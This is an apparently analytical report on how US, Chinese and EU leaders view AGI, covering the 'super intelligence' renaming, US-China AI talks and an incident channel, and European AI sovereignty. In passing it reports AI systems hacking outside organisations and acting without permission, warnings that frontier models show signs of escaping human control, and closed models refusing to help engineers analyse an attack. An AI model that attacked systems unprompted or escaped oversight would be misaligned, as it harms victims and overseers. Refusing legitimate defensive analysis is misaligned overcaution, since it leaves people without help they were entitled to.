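Trump's own comments on regulation also softened. In a *60 Minutes* interview that aired on 8 November, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country "in a deep second position". In May he had hesitated over a voluntary order because it might get in the way of America's lead. By November he seemed willing to let the lead shrink, but not to lose it. However, one interview answer is weak evidence of a lasting change.

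### "It might be too super"

In late October Trump criticised the Wall Street Journal for not using the new term, "super intelligence", and promised to ban "AI" from "all relevant documents". He has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". On 20 October the State Department extended the new term to emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The government's AI.gov website used "AI" 45 times on 2 October. By the end of the month it was titled "SI.gov" and didn't use "AI" at all.

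Other parts of the government were slower to change their wording. The Pentagon announced a project using the old terms the day after the order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview that week. Giella reported on 6 December that most officials were complying but the wording was still mixed. On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the initiative a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

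Elected politicians don't have to follow the order, and most haven't. EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis in which only one in 12 sampled posts by Republican politicians used the new term. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model that had reached or was close to superintelligence, which would restore the meaning researchers gave the term.

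Giella reports that Trump defended the name again on 4 December. Trump said, "It's not artificial, it's super," but added that it "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

### What Trump and his officials seem to believe

That remark and his claim of a new era in the September order are some of the best evidence that Trump has come to expect superintelligence. The heads of leading AI companies had also told him in person that transformative AI was close. But he usually uses the term for AI that already exists. In the *60 Minutes* interview, he said he used it because "it really is super intelligence". Unless he believes that today's systems are already superintelligent in the researchers' sense, he is using the word as praise rather than as a forecast.

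A president who expected superintelligence soon would have reason to plan for it, but such a plan is hard to find. Neither the June tests nor the September definition sets a threshold for general ability. In early December the administration was still willing to license sales of some advanced chips to China, which doesn't fit well with expecting superintelligence soon. He may expect it and not have acted on it, but in that case the expectation isn't yet shaping much policy.

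Promotion explains the new name much better. Trump said at the UN that he disliked how the old name sounded. He let his followers vote on the new one and kept the old definition. He had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense. But promotion can't explain why his administration made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, or why it put the head of the intelligence services in charge of the "Super Intelligence Force".

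Fear of specific dangers explains those decisions better. The June order followed the alarm about Mythos and dealt almost entirely with hacking. The accord came after AI systems had hacked outside organisations, and it added a promise to prevent such attacks. In both cases officials responded to an ability that AI had already demonstrated. This doesn't show that they doubt AGI, because an official who privately expected superintelligence by 2030 might also have started with hacking, the danger he could most easily demonstrate to a sceptical president.

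Most likely, Trump chose the name to promote the technology, while the policies came mainly from concern about hacking and, after July, about AI systems acting without permission. This assessment could change if Kratsios proposes to reserve "Super Intelligence" for systems that outperform the best human experts. That would be the first sign in American law that the administration thinks such systems are coming.

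## What China's leaders believe about AGI and the race

Four days after Trump told the United Nations that AI was now "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply did not show what Chinese leaders expect from the technology. Trump often talks about AI off the cuff, but Xi Jinping usually speaks from prepared texts, so outsiders have to infer Xi's beliefs from speeches, plans, party journals and set phrases.

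Most analysts who study what Beijing believes conclude that it sees itself in a long competition over AI but isn't racing to reach AGI first. That is probably true of the government, but it describes several Chinese companies poorly. In 2026, party publications also became much more open about the danger of losing control of AI.

### What counts as evidence

Each kind of evidence has its own weakness:

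| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches | The line that officials have to follow | They are general enough to fit several beliefs |
| Five-year plans | What ministries and provinces should work on | Key terms can be ambiguous |
| Party journals and newspapers | What the party lets its members read and say | An article may express only its author's view |
| Company leaders' statements | What companies are aiming for | Speakers want to please investors and officials |
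| Spending and computing power | What the state actually does | The same data centre can serve several aims |

Set phrases in party writing need to be read with particular care. On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China should build systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. He also said that AI must always remain "under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Party writers repeated the passage for months. Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, still quoted it in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, on 1 December. Party writers are supposed to repeat Xi's words, so ten articles that do so are not ten independent signs of alarm, and what a writer adds to those words is more informative.

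Chinese policy documents are also hard to interpret because the term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can mean "general-purpose AI". Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that readers could safely assume the weaker meaning when Beijing used the term in 2017. But the five-year plan of March 2026 lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so there it probably means AGI.

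### The case that Beijing isn't racing

The plan's wording on AGI is mild, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In the translation Qian quotes, the plan's instruction is to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". That passage gives no date for reaching AGI, and the executive summary doesn't mention AGI. The passage also promotes models for particular industries and calls for using valuable applications to improve the technology.

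The government puts far more emphasis on AI Plus, its drive to spread AI through industry, services and public administration. Kyle Chan told Brookings that Chinese leaders want AI in factories, schools, hospitals and drug research, much as they earlier wanted computers and the internet everywhere. He called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Some prominent Chinese figures describe the country's priorities in the same way. Qian cites Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, who says that China uses AI to solve practical problems of development while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions. (Huawei sells equipment for deploying AI, so Ren has a commercial reason to prefer that emphasis.)

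AI Plus suggests, but doesn't prove, that Xi doesn't expect the first AGI to settle the contest within three years. Putting AI into millions of workplaces takes longer than that, so it would be an odd priority if he did. But a government that expected AGI might also want factories and offices to be ready to use it.

Chinese companies' open models are also evidence against the idea that China's leaders believe the AI race has a finish line. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026) presents low prices and open weights as the Chinese route, in contrast to the closed models of leading American companies. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. A state that thought the first AGI would bring lasting dominance would have a strong reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models. However, a company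 that is slightly behind can gain users by giving its models away, whatever its government believes.

Efficiency is weaker evidence than openness. Zhou writes that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but activates only about 104 billion of them at a time, or less than 4%. This makes the model much cheaper to run. But any company short of chips would want such a design, especially one racing to AGI.

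Some party theorists deny that AI could ever be more than a tool. In June 2026, Hongqi Wengao published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay in which Yang Jianlei argued that AI is, in Marxist terms, a new instrument of production, not "digital life" or a separate mind. Yang warned that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang also denied that AI has consciousness, moral responsibility or values of its own. This does not rule out AGI, because a machine could lack all of these and still outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

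### AGI in companies and state laboratories

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2025 that his company was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. These statements may be partly salesmanship, as similar statements in America may be. Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), for example, explained his plan for AGI in an interview just before the company went public.

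State laboratories are also interested in AGI, though they have less to sell. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring alternative routes to AGI that involve giving AI a body. According to Qian, many Chinese researchers expect a model to learn first from pictures and sound as well as text, and then to learn to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. A robot would act on the prediction, and the result would go back into the model as training data to improve the next prediction.

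Leading American companies are betting on a faster loop, recursive self-improvement through software. This requires enormous amounts of computing power, which China lacks. China does have plenty of the factories needed to make robots. Qian thinks the shortage of computing power, the government's emphasis on practical uses and sincere scientific conviction all pushed Chinese researchers toward robots. An American analyst who looked only for a giant data centre and a secret software project might therefore overlook a Chinese attempt at AGI.

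Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes the most direct case against the view that the party is indifferent to AGI. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Johnson concludes that the "Party-state" sees general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary".

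The description of how the state and companies divide the work is useful, but the conclusion about belief is too strong. Wu's remark is evidence of what the head of Alibaba thinks, or of what he wants investors to think. Computing centres are as necessary for running AI in factories as for training an AGI, so building them doesn't show that China's leaders believe in AGI.

There is better evidence that China's leaders have listened to people who believe in AGI. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session that Xi chaired. According to Qian, Zheng thinks that AGI requires a machine not only to process data but also to sense its surroundings, including people, and adjust its behaviour to them. Qian also points out that parts of the 2026 plan match language that AGI-minded scientists were already using, such as "swarm intelligence"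 for groups of AI agents. But the briefing isn't evidence that the leaders agreed with Zheng about AGI, or that he spent much of the session on it.

By late 2026, Chinese companies were openly discussing recursive self-improvement. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called it a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

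Other Chinese organizations had also started using AI to develop AI. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers considered purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute was also feeding records of its AI agents' work directly back into training. Qian says that neither organization mentioned recursive self-improvement, and that the institute described its work in terms of the government's AI Plus targets.

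A laboratory that wants public money has good reason to describe its AGI research as AI Plus work, and a company can automate its programming just to save money. Counting mentions of AGI in Chinese documents is therefore a poor way to find out who is trying to build it.

jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but don't expect it to go far beyond them. This might explain why their leaders seem less afraid of it than many of their American counterparts, though Wu, who wants superintelligence, is an obvious exception.

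None of this amounts to a government race to AGI, but some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build it, with help from a state that wants powerful AI for many purposes. The Wire China's September 2025 headline, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, was still a defensible description of the Chinese government a year later, but it fit poorly with Zhipu's plans for a self-training model.

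### How the language of danger changed in 2026

The People's Daily published a Chinese scientist's warning about superintelligence six months before Xi's speech. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), published in January 2026, is a discussion of why superintelligence had attracted attention around the world. Peng Fei, a commentator at the newspaper, said that some developed countries were developing it at full speed. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, replied that an AI "arms race" would do incalculable harm. He doubted that the usual method of training models on human feedback would work on a superintelligence. Zeng said it would be better to slow down a little than to lead human society into a danger from which it could not recover.

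Zeng was speaking for himself, and his job is to focus on safety. Xi's call in July to keep AI under human control carried much more authority but was much vaguer. Two days after the speech, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the party's theory journal, Qiushi, explained what Xi meant when he said that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. It listed the risks as biased algorithms, people trapped in information bubbles, misuse of data and a wider gap between rich and poor, but did not include AI acting against its developers' wishes.

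OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 24 July the same website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, in which Zhong (2026) wrote that a growing number of people considered loss of control a "real" risk and no longer science fiction. Zhong explained that a system pursuing one goal with enough tools can combine hundreds of small steps, each apparently safe, into something its designers never imagined. The incident is the obvious explanation for the difference between the two commentaries, though two is a small sample.

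Party writers also used the incident against the United States. Zhong blamed it on an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Meng (2026), in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, concluded from it that open models can make everyone safer. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack, several closed models refused to help because of their safety guardrails, so the engineers finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they ran on their own computers. This is a good example, but an attacker can also download an open model and remove its guardrails.

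Some preparations for AI escaping control were under way. Meng mentions that the government had ordered a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. Zhang, who runs a provincial academy of social sciences, listed loss of control among AI's risks. He wanted regular emergency drills, and he wanted high-risk systems to have close monitoring, audit trails and people ready to take over. Most of these measures are recommendations, so they don't show that China could contain a runaway AI system. An official who doubted AGI could still support them, as with the American kill switch bills.

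In September three researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that AI might destroy humanity within the decade. The Global Times, a party-run newspaper, reported the warning to Chinese readers in an article translated by Cowhig (2026). But Beijing dismissed such talk as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay the same week that didn't mention extinction. His greatest worry was that deepfakes and influence campaigns would damage social stability, followed by cyberattacks.

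Puel (2026) reached a similar view of the leadership that month in the French journal Le Grand Continent. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the party's need to stay in control. When Chinese leaders speak of keeping AI controllable, they may be thinking of their own control of society as well as humanity's control of machines.

### Does the Qiushi article signal policy?

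On 16 November 2026, Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, in which Qing (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected, and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

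Readers disagree about the translation as well as the significance. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can mean an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, or an "intelligence burst", which might just mean fast progress. The first meaning seems more likely, because Qing writes elsewhere in the article that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution. The warning about human survival remains under either translation.

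The best reason to treat the article as a policy signal is that it appeared in Qiushi, the journal that explains the party's thinking to its members. Its editors are very unlikely to have let an author raise the subject of human extinction by accident. The article also came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have wanted to show both Chinese officials and Americans that Beijing took the subject seriously.

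But the warning takes up one sentence of a long article, and Qing's recommendations barely address it. Qing doesn't call for slowing AI development. Instead, Qing asks governments to leave industry room to experiment and to start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. This choice of priorities suggests that Qing doesn't expect an intelligence explosion soon. Qing also devotes a passage to the AI gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models.

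The phrase also doesn't seem to have become standard yet. Zhang's People's Daily article on controlling AI, published two weeks later, mentioned loss of control but not the intelligence explosion or the threat to human survival. One provincial academic's wording is weak evidence of a change in policy. It would be far stronger evidence if Xi or a Politburo document used the phrase.

For now, the article is best read as permission for officials and scholars to discuss a threat to human survival in a party journal without seeming disloyal or hysterical. This matters because people in China's political system watch official language for guidance, but it is a much smaller change than deciding to treat superintelligence as a national emergency.

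### Chinese doubts about the benefits of AI

Other Chinese writers doubt that AI has delivered much so far. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an essay by Jiang Yuhao, who argued that Trump's new name did nothing to solve three problems:

- Companies have spent huge sums on AI, but productivity has risen mainly among software developers and data-centre operators. Other industries have seen little improvement.
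- AI handles tasks that people can put into explicit rules, such as editing documents and summarising meetings. It can't master the unspoken knowledge that skilled workers use in a factory. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell.
- A few large companies control the money and computing power for research. They prefer AI that replaces or monitors workers to AI that helps them.

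Jiang's first argument is about AI's effects so far, so it is compatible with AGI arriving soon. Productivity can rise slowly for years while companies learn to use AI, even as new models become much more capable. The second argument would be a reason to doubt AGI itself, but it has become weaker for office work, since AI agents now do far more than summarise meetings. It is more convincing for physical work, where robots still have to handle materials and machines that no manual fully describes.

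Jiang aims most of this criticism at America and recommends open models, public computing power and AI Plus, which would let small firms and ordinary workers adapt AI to their trades. But AI Plus depends on AI becoming useful in the factories where Jiang says it struggles. If Polanyi's paradox is as serious as Jiang thinks, China's diffusion policy could disappoint too. Chinese scientists who want to train AI through robots are trying to solve the same problem, since a robot might learn some of what workers know but can't put into words.

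### How Beijing reads American talk of a race

Chinese commentators tend to describe the race as something Americans are doing to the rest of the world. Qing accuses "individual countries" of turning AI into a security issue, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. Qing says this has damaged trust between the great powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University object to the history behind such policies. They argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons hides how differently the two technologies work, and that a Cold War framework ignores all but two countries.

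Chinese writers still accept that countries are competing over AI. Zhou says that every major country treats AI as a way to gain a strategic advantage in future development, and notes with satisfaction that the gap between American and Chinese models keeps narrowing. R. David Edelman told Brookings that the race was "more baked into the dynamic in China". He thought American politicians more often used it to justify policies they already wanted. His view fits the other evidence if he meant a race for economic and technological leadership, but it would be much harder to support if he meant a race to AGI.

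American policy has affected Chinese policy most clearly through chip controls, which strengthened Beijing's determination to make its own chips. In an essay in Hongqi Wengao, Yang admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips, but argues that outside pressure can push the country away from the West's reliance on sheer computing power. China would have wanted its own chip industry even if Americans had never talked about AGI, because a shortage of advanced chips also affects ordinary AI.

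It is much harder to show that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy on AGI. Beijing might have included AGI in the 2026 plan in response to Washington, but Chinese scientists had been promoting the idea at home for years. As of May 2026, there was also no sign that Beijing was pooling its computing power.

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk. The United States had used export controls against Anthropic's best models less than a month earlier, so Chinese officials may have been copying Washington or may have shared its worries about hacking. Such limits would weaken the argument that China's openness shows it isn't racing. But Xi praised openness in his speech ten days after the Reuters report, and in August DeepSeek published the weights of its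 new V4 Pro model for anyone to download.

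## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, although Trump still said that whoever won at AI would win. Their meetings test whether leaders who believe in an AI race will refuse to cooperate.

By December, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to one American official, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of this required either country to develop AI more slowly, so the meetings show only that leaders who believe in a race can still agree to measures that don't slow them down.

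### Beijing in May

US and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the planned second round of talks never got onto the agenda after Trump returned to office.

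At their Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but doesn't mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement four days after the summit, when a reporter asked about it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman as saying that the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to hold talks between their governments.

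In interviews about the agreement, Trump said the leaders had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026). Non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals are an easy subject to start with, because neither government has to promise to restrain itself. But the subject could still become awkward for Beijing, because Chinese companies publish some of their best models for anyone to download.

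Bessent saw America's lead as a bargaining advantage and wanted to build American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Chinese experts wanted a more equal arrangement. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* cites Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who proposed that the two countries exchange incident reports and methods of testing models. Cai said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

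Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called the agreement to talk a significant outcome that had attracted little attention. Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the first dialogue had only just taken place.

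### Washington in September

Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced the year's first written agreement on AI, and each government published its own version. The American text, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

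The two texts match closely enough to show that both governments agreed to the same things. They differ mainly on the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the term but that the two sides could seek consensus as AI developed, which would be unnecessary if they had already agreed (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). The White House seems to have reported a polite reply as an agreement, which is a reason for caution about what American officials said after the next meeting.

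Neither government has defined an "incident". Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Under that proposal, each side would still decide what threatens its own security. If an AI agent escaped from a test for an hour and did no damage, one government might report it and the other might not.

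The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Chinese text lists this separately and doesn't connect it with AI.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the visit more warmly. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, and that the two countries should not "guard against each other". American officials were much more cautious. On the day of the summit, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

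### Shenzhen in November

On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), they met for an hour, in which they also had to discuss trade, Iran and Taiwan.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). These may not be his exact words, because the website has probably translated his remarks back into English. It quotes him as telling Xi that China had "limitless demand" for American farm goods, whereas Ng quotes him as saying "insatiable appetite". On the same day, Trump told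 the other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

In a television interview the next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

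Those two promises differ, because a drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but might not break the second. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who studies each strike before approving it, or one who has ten seconds to veto a hundred strikes. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

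The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't report that Trump agreed. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, so it was an obvious place for Beijing to announce an agreement on military AI, but Beijing announced none there.

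Xi may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent turned into a commitment, or Xi may have agreed and Beijing prefers not to publicise limits on its armed forces. The second explanation is plausible because Xi had already accepted human control over nuclear decisions in 2024. But officials' spoken accounts of these meetings are unreliable. Fudan University notes that after the May summit Trump said chip controls "didn't come up", and then that they "did come up".

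### Which promises anyone could check

| Point | Who has confirmed it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Both governments, in writing | See whether officials meet |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Use it, though neither side can tell what the other leaves out |
| A military memorandum on crises | Both governments | See whether they sign it |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Impossible until somebody defines them |
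| People involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | No method announced |

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November, so even the simplest of these checks is difficult. The Korea Times suggested that the exchange might mean the presidents' own meeting, in which case less than an hour of talks in Shenzhen may have counted.

The military understanding would be hard to verify even if both governments published it. From the outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software launched by itself. Neither country would let the other read its targeting software, and either could change the software after an inspection. The understanding could still have some effect inside each country's armed forces, where an officer could cite it against a commander who wanted to remove people from a decision.

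### What the leaders had to believe

A leader could accept all of these points and still think superintelligence is science fiction. He would have reason to keep AI models away from terrorists if he believed that current models could help them. He would have reason to want an incident channel if he believed that an AI system might attack something without permission, as several did in the summer of 2026, and that the victim might blame a government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned before the Beijing summit that other countries might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An AGI sceptic may also be more likely than most people to doubt a machine's judgement, which is a reason to keep people in military decisions.

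Someone who expects superintelligence would probably find the agreements inadequate, because an officer approving plans from a system much smarter than any general might not be able to tell a good plan from a disastrous one. A leader worried about this would want limits on the AI systems either country builds, but the two governments have not announced any.

The agreements also fit the belief in a race, even one with a finish line, because companies can keep training models while diplomats talk. In one interview, Bessent said both that keeping people in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

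An agreement to slow down AI development would be a much harder test of whether the two countries can cooperate because, as in the stag hunt, each leader would have to trust the other to hold back. Nothing that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 required that much trust. They still met three days after the new chip restrictions, so the two governments can compete and talk in the same week, but that may be partly because so little depended on the talks.

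### Whether a narrow channel is worth having

Many analysts expected little from the talks. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult. The earlier Geneva talks had also lapsed after one round. A channel also helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

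CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites other analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and preferred cooperation on narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk, including communication about AI incidents.

Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent running on Chinese computers shut down an American port. Suppose officials in Washington think there is a 40% chance that Beijing ordered the shutdown. Suppose also that if it was an accident, there is a 90% chance that Beijing would report it through the channel and hand over convincing technical records, and that if it was an attack, there is a 20% chance that Beijing would manage to fake such a report.

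In 100 cases like this, 60 would be accidents and 40 attacks. Washington would receive reports of 54 of the accidents and eight of the attacks. Given a report, the chance that Beijing had ordered an attack would therefore fall from 40% to about 13% (8 out of 62), which might be enough to prevent retaliation.

If Beijing could fake a report 90% of the time, a report would leave Washington's estimate at 40%. A channel that carries only reassurances would therefore do little, but it could help a lot if it also let engineers compare records.

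A channel can also make silence more alarming. In the original example, Washington would hear nothing in 38 cases, and 32 of those would be attacks, so silence would raise its estimate of the chance of an attack to 84%. But Beijing might be silent only because a Chinese company hadn't yet told it about an accident. The channel would be safer if both countries required their companies to report serious incidents quickly.

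Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing there on what counts as an incident would help the channel more than another statement about human control would.

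## Governments outside the United States and China

Most governments don't expect their countries to lead in AI. Those that believe in a race worry less about losing it than about depending on the winner, because a foreign supplier could raise its prices or cut off their access. They usually respond by building computing capacity at home, backing domestic AI companies or keeping close ties with one of the leaders.

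Events in 2026 gave these governments reason to worry about relying on American and Chinese models. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, and in July Chinese regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's models. In December, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited American and Chinese restrictions when she called for investment "where the risks of dependency are the greatest", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

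A government can worry about depending on foreign AI without expecting AGI. Suppose a country's hospitals rely on an American model, and keeping a weaker domestic one ready costs €5 million a year. If the hospitals lost the American model for a year, the domestic one would save them €60 million, so keeping it ready is worthwhile if the chance of that happening in a given year is above about 8%. But Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days. In an interruption that short, the domestic model would save about €3 million, less than the €5 million annual cost of keeping it ready.

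If a government believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, and its own country is years behind, it has little to gain by moving from tenth place to fifth. On that view, it would do better to ally itself with the likely winner, or to press both the United States and China to stop. Spending on domestic AI makes more sense if the contest lasts for decades.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

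Von der Leyen has made one of the boldest AI forecasts of any political leader. At a conference on the EU budget in May 2025, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that the Commission now expected it in 2026. She was arguing that the next long-term budget should be more flexible, because nobody could tell where technology would be by the end of it. She did not announce a plan for AGI.

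That November, dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to retract the statement. The Commission had supported it with remarks by the heads of American AI companies, which the scientists dismissed as marketing. They had a good point about the evidence, since the Commission was using the claim in an argument about public money. But company heads' forecasts have been more accurate than most, and "approach human reasoning" is too vague to be judged right or wrong.

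### Gigafactories and sovereignty

EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton were due to brief them (Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026)). Mensch runs Mistral, the French company that many Europeans hope will reduce their reliance on American AI, and Hinton warns that people may lose control of the technology. The leaders moved faster on reducing this reliance than on AI governance. Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal for their next meeting, while António Costa, who chairs these meetings, said they would return to governance in February 2027 (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)).

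A note prepared for the meeting listed Europe's dependence on foreign computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). The Commission's main response is to build seven "gigafactories", large data centres for developing AI. It invited bids in July (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)), and von der Leyen expects the centres to attract about €30 billion. But Stanciuc reports that a dispute between member states over the EU's 2028–2034 budget had delayed the plan.

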